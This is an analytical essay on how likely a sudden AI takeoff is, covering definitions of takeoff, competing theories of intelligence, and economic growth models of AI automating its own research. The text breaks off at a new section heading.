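# Estimating the Probability of a Sudden AI Takeoff When Intelligence Is Poorly Understood

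## What a sudden takeoff is and why its probability is hard to state

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. It is sudden, or discontinuous, if capability jumps ahead of its earlier trend by many years' worth of progress, which would leave people little time to react. This matters now because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that success could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and they asked governments to start preparing. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

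There is no agreed probability for a sudden takeoff, partly because intelligence is poorly understood and partly because people who give a probability often have different events in mind.

### Speed and continuity

A takeoff can be fast without being sudden. Suppose an index of AI capability has doubled every year for a decade and stands at 100 on January 1. Company A follows that trend all year and reaches 200, then on December 31 switches on a new design that scores 102,400. Company B reaches 102,400 on the same day without a sudden jump, because its systems' scores double about every five weeks.

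| Date | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 100 | 100 |
| End of March | 119 | 566 |
| End of June | 141 | 3,200 |
| End of September | 168 | 18,100 |
| December 31 | 200, then 102,400 | 102,400 |

Company A's last step is nine doublings, or nine years of progress at the old pace, in one day. That is a discontinuous takeoff. Company B covers the same distance by the same date but passes through every level in between, which makes it a fast continuous takeoff. By the end of March anyone watching Company B knows that something has changed, and has nine months in which to study systems of middling power. With Company A the warning and the thing itself arrive together. (Somebody who checks the index only on January 1 and December 31 will record the same two numbers for both companies, so the distinction is only visible to people who measure often enough.)

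AI progress can be continuous and still dangerously fast. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimeter away but skiing down would be dangerous. The essay discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress. He expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Progress in this forecast is continuous, but four years is very little time to rewrite a country's laws.

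### How the debate began

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good tacitly assumed this step would repeat, with each machine designing its successor. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could improve so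 quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Two essays from 2018 gave the gradual view its modern form. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that a cruder version of any powerful AI will come first and will already change the world a great deal. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, examined eleven arguments for a large jump near human-level AI and found none convincing, but still called the question open.

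### Four events

At least four different events go by the name of a sudden or fast takeoff.

1. **A jump off the trend.** One technical advance lifts some measure of AI ability far above the level that its past trend would predict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expresses the size of the jump in years: how long progress at the old rate would have needed to bring the same gain. In the records of chess programs, for instance, it finds a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. The measure needs an existing trend. The first unit of any new product is infinitely many years ahead of zero, so AI Impacts handles such cases separately.

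2. **A software intelligence explosion.** AI improves the software of AI, the better software does more and better research, and progress keeps accelerating although the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Chan and colleagues speak of an intelligence explosion when advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* counts the software loop as one of three that could drive such an explosion, so event 2 is only one way to get there. It deserves particular attention because a company can put an improved program to work almost at once, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for factories.

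3. **Christiano's economic test.** World output doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times anything the world economy manages today, and Christiano calls a future "slow" if that comes first. "Slow" in this debate is therefore a term of art. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same ratio to past growth at any speed, asking whether output had ever doubled in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n*. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, the earlier of them around the start of agriculture and resting on very sparse data.

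4. **Bostrom's fast takeoff.** AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff "moderate" if it lasts months or years and "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the book, relates, Bostrom pictures AI reaching a "crossover" after human level, where the AI itself supplies most of what drives its further growth. Later a single system matches the whole of human civilization.

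### One future, several verdicts

Suppose a company automates its AI research and keeps the results private. For ten months each new system is slightly better than the last, and at the end the company holds AI that is six years ahead of the old trend. Event 2 has happened, but Event 4 has not, since ten months counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Whether Event 1 has happened depends on the observer. The company's engineers saw rapid but gradual progress, while the public, which learns of the work only on release day, sees a jump of six years. Event 3 is undecided because the world economy has not yet changed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can conflict in this way when capability advances rapidly inside a laboratory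 before anyone deploys it.

Event 1 can also occur without event 2. One discovery might put AI ten years ahead of its trend, after which progress returns to its old pace.

Event 3 can also occur without a jump in AI itself. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that this can happen because AI may be a negligible part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. A reply beneath the post, evidently from Christiano, considers the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor and world output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was a little over 1, so the total had already climbed from about 101 to 200. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small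 shortfall, so the four-year doubling barely comes first.

Now suppose AI output grows tenfold a year, again at a constant rate. The total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, which raises the total from 112.5 to 225. In the previous four years the total grew by only an eighth, and adding ordinary human growth would still leave it far short of doubling. Event 3 therefore happens even though the growth rate of AI output never changes.

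In real economies, people and AI systems make each other more productive. According to the reply, this should slow the takeoff considerably. Someone who answered the reply thinks the effect is small enough to ignore in practice. This disagreement is about economics, so evidence about how AI works internally would not settle it alone.

The same reply shows how much the probability depends on the event chosen. Its writer raised the probability of event 3 from 30% in the original essay to 40–50%, with most of that in worlds close to the boundary between a pass and a fail. The writer put an abrupt "teleportation" to far more powerful AI at under 10% and falling. These are one person's beliefs at one moment, and a reader learns very little from "40%" or "under 10%" without knowing which event it refers to.

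### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Even if everyone agrees to talk about event 2, its probability is still hard to state, as dice help to show. Someone who throws a fair die can list every outcome and knows the chance of each. Decision theorists usually call this *risk*, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains. If the die has unknown weights, the gambler can still list the outcomes but does not know their chances. This is *ambiguity*, and the gambler can resolve it by throwing the die six hundred times and counting the results.

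In other situations, nobody can list the possible outcomes. A chemist asked in 1850 to assign probabilities to the materials people would wear in 1950 could not have included nylon. Decision theorists reserve the word *uncertainty* for such cases. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie the standard theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to them.

People who plan for climate change or water supply use a related idea called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* says that it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. For a sudden takeoff, the biggest difficulty is choosing the model. The four events can at least be described, so nobody is quite in the chemist's position, but there are no past takeoffs to count,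 and the first one may leave no opportunity to apply its lessons. People therefore reason from models, and they disagree about which one fits. AI might behave like earlier technologies, like the evolution of the human brain, or like an economy in which the workers can be copied. Each comparison draws on different evidence and leads to a different probability. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

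People can still give a probability for a sudden takeoff. On one respectable view, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that will happen once or never. But if one careful person says 2% and another says 40%, they have not agreed on any experiment that would decide between them. The gap mostly reflects three things that nobody knows about intelligence.

The probability of a sudden takeoff depends partly on what intelligence is. If intelligence rests on a single simple principle, discovering that principle could greatly increase AI's ability all at once. If it is a large collection of separate skills and facts, AI has to acquire them piece by piece, and a sudden takeoff looks much less likely.

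The measured size of a jump also depends on the scale used to extend the earlier trend. Company A's jump counted as nine years of progress because the example extended the old trend as a series of doublings. An analyst who extended it as a straight line, at the 100 points gained that year, would count the same jump as more than a thousand years. AI Impacts openly relies on judgment to choose how to extend a trend, and it is hard to see an alternative when the quantity being measured has no natural unit. Recent mathematical models of the feedback loop mostly avoid the problem by tracking efficiency, meaning how much AI labor a given amount of computing power supplies. Ord observes that this sidesteps the "extremely thorny issues" of measuring intelligence. However, such models describe an "efficiency explosion", and an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modeled.

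The last unknown is how intelligence grows with computing power and research effort. Doubling either might double the rate of progress, or raise it by much less because the easy ideas are gone. Good's argument depends on this relationship, because a machine that designs a slightly better machine sets off an explosion only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Chan and colleagues, who want attention to the danger at the highest levels of government, describe the existing evidence on whether this feedback loop can overcome such obstacles as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

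## Theories of intelligence and what each implies about a sudden takeoff

Researchers in this debate hold four main views of what intelligence is. It may be a single general method, a large collection of separate tools, a quantity that grows smoothly with computing power, or the ability to learn new skills quickly. The views overlap, and it is reasonable to give some weight to each, but they have quite different implications for how likely a sudden jump in AI ability is.

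### One method or many tools

Yudkowsky thinks a fairly small core of mental mechanisms produces most of human intelligence. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and brains of the same design later built nuclear reactors. No human ancestor had to deal with a reactor, so he infers that the mechanisms that handle axes and rivals must be general enough to handle reactors too. Finding a missing part of this core could therefore give AI many abilities at once.

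AI Impacts calls this idea "one algorithm" and lists further reasons to take it seriously. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental moves used in a game of Go may be nearly all that a wide range of intellectual work requires. But many inventions are simple, and large jumps in technology are still rare, so simplicity alone does not make a jump likely. The argument also changes if researchers already have the method, because they would then mostly need enough hardware to run it, and hardware usually accumulates gradually.

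The size of the jump depends on how many discoveries are still missing. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts the remaining discoveries as "few" if AI needs at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning and at most nine smaller breakthroughs. These counts are rough because the essay has no settled definition of a breakthrough. If the steps are of similar size, the last one covers much of the distance when there are only a few, but hardly any when there are a hundred. An exception is what the essay calls "missing gears", where a field makes steady progress on the parts but still sees a jump when the last part goes in. Just as a clock with 99% of its gears does not work 99% as well, doing 99% of the work of copying a human brain into a computer presumably does not produce anything like 99% of the brain's abilities.

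Hanson, by contrast, sees intelligence as a large stock of separate tools, skills and knowledge. A brilliant chess player with no medical training cannot treat a patient. On this view, one insight improves one tool among thousands, so a single project will struggle to outrun the rest of the world. This was a central issue in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Piecemeal progress can still be quick. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Hanson expects neither a jump nor an intelligence explosion, but he thinks the world economy could double every few weeks or months once advanced AI has matured.

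The toolbox view gets some support from the difficulty of ranking minds. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which every agent can be ranked, although neither discusses intelligence at length in his books.

The chance of a sudden takeoff also depends on how far intelligence can make up for missing knowledge. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere. A more intelligent agent picks a good hypothesis more often, but each test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. If one agent spots the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both otherwise guess, the first can be at most nine times as fast.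 In a version with slow tests, meant to resemble physical experiments, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 with quick digital tests.

Much of this result follows from the setup. The model caps the benefit of intelligence in advance, because no agent can do better than choose perfectly, and agents in it cannot invent faster tests. The lesson is probably sound for fields such as drug development, where trials cannot be rushed. It is weaker for AI research, which happens mostly on computers, and Luuk accepts that the constraint is looser for purely digital work.

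### A smooth quantity or the speed of learning

On the third view, ability rises steadily with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. The main evidence for this view comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size and to the computing power and data used to train it. These are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. If the first increase removes a tenth, the next removes a tenth of what is left. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such curves fall well short of the growth an intelligence explosion needs.

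Christiano expects a cruder version of any powerful AI to come first, because developers are always looking for ways to make AI more useful. Yudkowsky objects that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. If each neutron in a nuclear pile sets off 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows until something stops it.

Christiano expects AI to speed up its own development, but the scaling view rules out skipping the intermediate stages of growth. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, he thinks growth will accelerate sharply but will include complete doublings of the economy that take about a year. People who hold this view can therefore think that a software intelligence explosion is quite likely and that a jump off the trend is very unlikely.

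In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that makes all such trends harder to interpret. He defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. Suppose two programs each win 90% of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after practicing on ten million games and the other after ten. They would tie on a leaderboard, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent.

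A forecaster who looks only at test scores can overestimate or underestimate how close a takeoff is. Scores might rise because systems have had more practice, with no gain in intelligence, in which case a takeoff is further away than it looks. Alternatively, somebody might build a system that learns a hundred times faster than its predecessors. Its scores might be unremarkable for a while on tests for which the older systems had trained heavily, before it overtakes them in one field after another. Chollet's definition leaves open whether learning efficiency will rise suddenly or gradually, but it implies that a steady rise in test scores is weak evidence against a sudden jump.

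### The argument from human evolution

The best-known case for a jump rests on the one time that high general intelligence is known to have appeared. It has five steps.

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share most of their design, and the two lines separated recently by evolutionary standards.
2. Humans are nevertheless far more powerful. Yudkowsky asks where the chimpanzee spaceships are that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.
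3. The change in brains caused the change in power.
4. AI resembles brains in this respect, so a modest change in an AI system's design or size could bring a similar gain.
5. Developers could make that change without spending years at the levels in between.

Few people dispute the first two steps. AI Impacts mentions some evidence for the third from humans. Brain size appears to correlate with intelligence, and modest differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in rare abilities such as devising new theories in physics.

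Christiano replies to the fourth step. Natural selection favored animals that survived and reproduced, and being good at technology did little to help a chimpanzee do either. Traits that aren't selected for can change abruptly as a by-product of something else, which also happens all the time in human engineering. But AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so usefulness should grow more evenly. AI Impacts adds that, on this view, if evolution had selected for the things humans are good at, there could have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities.

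Yudkowsky answers that this explains why the jump happened when it did, but that a small change to a brain much like a chimpanzee's still produced competence at problems no ancestor had ever faced. In his view, such changes therefore exist, and AI researchers might hit on one.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims, which makes the dispute easier to judge. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture. This depends on whether some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, a large gain was available for a long time but was not selected for. The second claim is that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. A jump would then require thousands of well-paid researchers to miss a simple and powerful idea for years.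 That seems less likely than evolution failing to produce a simple and useful change, although researchers follow fashions, and an idea that is simple in hindsight can be hard to find.

Another reply is that the third step is at least partly wrong. People with brains much like ours lived with stone tools for tens of thousands of years, and someone born today with an engineer's talent but raised alone in a forest would not build a reactor either. Language and teaching allowed each generation to keep what earlier ones had learned, and AI Impacts is unsure whether human success comes from better individual minds or a better group mind. If culture explains most of that success, the great human advance was a new way to accumulate knowledge. Large AI models already learn from the written record of that knowledge, so they may not have a second advance of the same kind ahead of them.

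Culture cannot fully explain human abilities, since chimpanzees raised among people do not develop them to a human level. Some change in the brain must have made cumulative culture possible. AI might also develop something better than human culture, for instance if one system could copy what it had learned directly into a million others. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the analogy behind a related argument, which holds that evolution built brains that learn far faster than evolution does, and that AI training might likewise produce an inner learner that outpaces the training.

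The fifth step is the weakest. Human abilities arose quickly compared with most of evolution, but through many generations of intermediate hominids. Yudkowsky reasons that 10,000 years is a very short time for evolution, so the corresponding stage in AI might last a month or an hour. Nobody knows the right way to convert between the two timescales. AI Impacts adds that humans are also an example of a species reaching human-level intelligence without going straight on to something far superior, though limits on the size and speed of brains may explain that.

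At least once, a fairly small change in the design of a mind opened up a huge range of new abilities, so such a change is possible. This is a good reason to keep considering the one-method view, but a single case, produced by a very different process, is not enough to estimate how likely such a change is in AI or how many months it would take.

### Does a smarter designer build a proportionately smarter machine?

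Even without a lucky discovery, AI might improve itself step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the most careful version of this argument. He aims to show that once AI is more intelligent than any human, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His crucial premise is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

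If each system is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 rounds. But if the gains halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers gives this second pattern as an example of how the thesis might fail. Whether an explosion occurs depends on which pattern is closer to the truth.

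The thesis by itself doesn't specify a speed. Forty-nine rounds would take about half a century at a year each, or less than a year at a week each. Chalmers claims only that superintelligence would follow within decades. Even the weekly version would be a fast continuous takeoff, so accepting all of Chalmers's claims gives no reason to expect a jump.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a general notion of intelligence. It requires that some ability, such as programming, helps a system create systems with more of that ability, and that gains in it lead to gains in other abilities people care about, such as skill in science. This answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale, but it leaves open how strongly programming is linked to other abilities. On the toolbox view, the link could be weak.

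His evidence for proportionality is thin. He says that relatively small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad raises two objections. First, the example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Second, the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. If the argument is about design ability alone, Turing was much more than a small step above average, and it is unclear whether his machines could design anything.

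Thorstad thinks that returns on research usually fall, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but their research effort became eighteen times less productive. More hardware also does not obviously bring proportionately more intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

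These objections are strong against the word "always" in Chalmers's thesis but weaker against an intelligence explosion, which can happen even as ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of AI's ability makes the next one twice as hard but also triples the research that AI can do, progress speeds up. Whether the second effect is larger than the first has to be measured, and can't be inferred from falling returns in fields where the researchers stayed human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter condition for an explosion, because in its model AI research must keep making AI both cheaper to run and more capable. Ord, however, proves that even shrinking gains can produce explosive growth if each round takes sufficiently less time than the last.

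Greater numbers and speed might also produce much of the effect that Chalmers attributed to intelligence. In a 2012 reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would be far beyond us even if none of its individual thoughts were better than theirs. *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 post presenting a reply by Davidson and a coauthor to critics such as Thorstad, led to an exchange about the benefit of numbers. The coauthor asks readers to imagine copying a talented researcher called Ava. Each new employee hired from a limited pool tends to be worse than the last, but the hundredth Ava is as good as the first. A commenter objects that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. Both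 points seem right, which suggests that copying helps a great deal at first and less later, unless developers can make the copies differ.

Chalmers does not claim to have settled the matter. In his 2012 reply, he calls proportionality the key issue and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who argued that a superteacher could teach even better teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". No such explosion has happened, perhaps because a human brain can absorb only so much. AI design may escape that limit, but the form of Good's argument does not show that it will.

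### What large trained models add

By late 2026, developers had used the same broad method to make systems that write software, prove long-open mathematical conjectures and control robots. They train a large neural network on a huge amount of text and other data, then train it further by rewarding success at tasks. They did not have to build a separate system for each subject, which fits the one-method view better than the toolbox view. Yudkowsky's 2021 description of such models as mostly memorizing patterns, and therefore general in a strangely shallow way, now fits poorly with systems that find new proofs.

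But this success also weakens the case for a jump. If the recipe is the core method, researchers found it years ago, and capabilities then improved rapidly but not overnight. The one-method view predicts a sudden jump only if something important is still missing.

Hanson's view has some support, because models train on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and developers add a great deal of training for particular skills. The scaling view also has support, because more computing power and data kept producing better models for years. However, scaling laws predict a model's average error, and a particular ability, such as running a research project, may or may not improve as smoothly.

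On Chollet's definition, the huge amount of training data means that the models are less intelligent than their scores suggest. Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The leading models now do well on it and on harder successors, which somewhat weakens the criticism. They may still learn much less from each example than people do, but it has become harder to design a test that shows this.

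The models also remain uneven. The same system can prove a theorem and then get a simple practical fact wrong. AI Impacts discusses how this unevenness might lead to jumps. A self-driving car that is good enough at everything to replace a human driver may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump as soon as such cars take over. Similarly, AI that matches human researchers at their hardest task might already be far ahead of them at the rest.

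Thorstad's arithmetic shows how much could depend on that hardest task. If AI makes nine-tenths of the steps in research instantaneous and people do the remaining tenth at the old pace, research becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad uses this to argue that bottlenecks will slow an explosion, but it also means that research could suddenly go far faster if one advance automated the whole of that last tenth, much as in the case of the missing gear. If developers automated it bit by bit, the speedup would grow from tenfold to twentyfold when a twentieth of the work was left, and to a hundredfold when a hundredth was left, which is steep but gives some warning. AI Impacts considers gradual replacement the normal case, because people usually combine a new technology with their own labor long before it can replace them.

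### Why the probability is neither near zero nor near one

To put the probability of a sudden takeoff near zero, we would have to be almost certain that AI lacks no important part of a general method, that no single bottleneck is holding back the rest of AI research, and that learning efficiency will not rise sharply while test scores look ordinary. The evidence on intelligence does not justify that much confidence in any of the three. Thorstad argues for low confidence in what he calls the singularity hypothesis, but that hypothesis requires growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is much more than a jump worth ten years of progress. He also allows that falling returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

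Assigning a sudden takeoff a probability near one requires assuming even more: that something important is missing, that it will arrive in one step, that nobody will build a useful partial version first, and that slow experiments or scarce chips will not hold back the result. The toolbox view and the scaling view each give a serious reason to doubt at least one of these assumptions, and results from large trained models have not refuted either view.

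Modest doubts keep the estimate away from both 0% and 100%. Someone who gives the one-method view a 20% chance of being right, and a jump a 25% chance if it is, must put the overall probability of a jump at 5% or more. Someone who gives the toolbox and scaling views a combined 50% chance, and a jump a 10% chance if either is right, cannot consistently go above 55%. Theories of intelligence alone do little to narrow the wide range between those figures.

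## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Economists can model AI that improves AI without settling what intelligence is. They need to link research effort to better software, and better software back to more research effort. For the first link, they use an equation from the study of economic growth. The second link is an assumption, and many disputes about these models are about whether it is a good one.

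### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published the equation that most of the models start from. In Ord's notation it reads:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In the AI version it is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
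- λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Jones allowed for lower values because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many people.
- β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the equation into one for the growth rate: δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. At β = 1, with the same number of researchers, every doubling of A halves the growth rate.

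With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this equation always slows. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four. Technology has nevertheless grown roughly exponentially. Jones argued that this happened because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

The returns ratio, r, is λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. At r = 2, for instance, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient.

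### Replacing the researchers

If AI does all the research, the labor available is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A, because doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues use similar arithmetic to estimate the size of such a workforce. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

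Putting C × A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Because the chips are fixed, only A changes on the right side of the equation. If λ > β (equivalently, r > 1), the growth rate of A rises as A rises. If λ < β, the growth rate falls as A rises. If λ = β, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the three cases with a toy example. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, but the next doubling takes more papers.

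| | Papers needed for successive doublings | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| r equal to 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| r above 1 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress accelerates in the last one because the workforce doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by only half.

Ord uses r for the exponent of A in the equation for the absolute rate of progress, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ = β, but they otherwise differ. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.4. Anyone comparing papers has to convert between the two definitions of r, of which λ/β is the more common.

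### A worked example

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. This λ is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress 2.6-fold, whereas Jones expected crowding. This may be because computing power was growing at the same time, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upward. The numbers are still useful as an illustration.

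With these values, λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, software is 512 times as efficient and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Infinitely many more doublings would then follow in less than two months.

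Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, solve the equation exactly for the same λ and β. They start A at a growth rate of 15.4% a month, which would double it in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. In the solution, A^(−0.39) falls in a straight line, and A is infinite when that line reaches zero. This happens after 1 ÷ (0.39 × 0.154) months, or about 16.7. (Growth already speeds up during the first doubling, which therefore takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling has to take the full 4.5 months, infinity comes after 19.)

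For comparison, lowering λ to 0.81 while keeping β and the starting growth rate the same gives r = 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last. The table shows how many times more efficient the software has become.

| Months since AI took over the research | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 26 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 10 | 377 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 12 | 4,100 |
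| 16.7 | 7.9 | 13 | infinite |

The three columns are hard to tell apart after six months.

Software can still improve quickly when r is below 1. All three columns start at today's pace, but the switch to AI researchers might make progress much faster before any feedback begins. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling takes longer than the last, software becomes about thirty times more efficient in under a year.

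### Where the equation stops working

The equation no longer describes anything real when A reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that chips have a maximum speed. Economists have also tested equations like Jones's against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion.

In a well-known case of taking such a curve too literally, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population in 1960. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite, and the date has since passed. Population growth had begun to slow within about a decade of the forecast. The hyperbola fitted the past well, but nobody could have used it to predict when it would stop fitting.

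Even so, a model that eventually fails may be accurate for long enough to matter. Ord observes that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time but over a very wide range of capability. In the worked example, software improves about 160-fold between months 12 and 16. If the equation broke down in month 16, it would still have described the most important four months fairly well.

A more realistic model would include a limit on how much software can improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) does this by lowering the returns ratio by the same amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit. Suppose the ratio starts at 1.4 and the limit is twenty doublings away, which is about a millionfold improvement. The ratio then drops by 0.07 with each doubling and falls below 1 after six. Progress is fastest at that point, when software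 is 64 times better than at the start, and slows over the remaining fourteen doublings. Forethought acknowledges that the true decline in the ratio could be steeper or gentler.

### Accelerating forever without reaching infinity

Ord shows that growth with no ceiling can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, acceleration always leads to infinity, but only because the growth rate rises as a fixed power of A. If it rises as the logarithm of A instead, the rate of progress is A × log A, and growth still overtakes every exponential. After *n* doublings, however, the growth rate is proportional to *n*, so later doublings take about a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of some fixed time. The sum of these fractions grows slowly but has no limit. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … takes 4 terms to pass 2 and 12,367 terms to pass 10, but it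 eventually passes every number. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take infinite time, so A is finite on any date.

In the worked example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. Ord uses the term "singular" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date and distinguishes it from growth that is merely faster than exponential.

The A × log A pattern could arise if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil argued in 2003 that this form was more plausible than one that reaches infinity in finite time, since it is hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the pattern would matter little by itself, because slight crowding, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily break it. Growth that is faster than exponential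 but doesn't reach infinity in finite time becomes the normal case only once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Generation time

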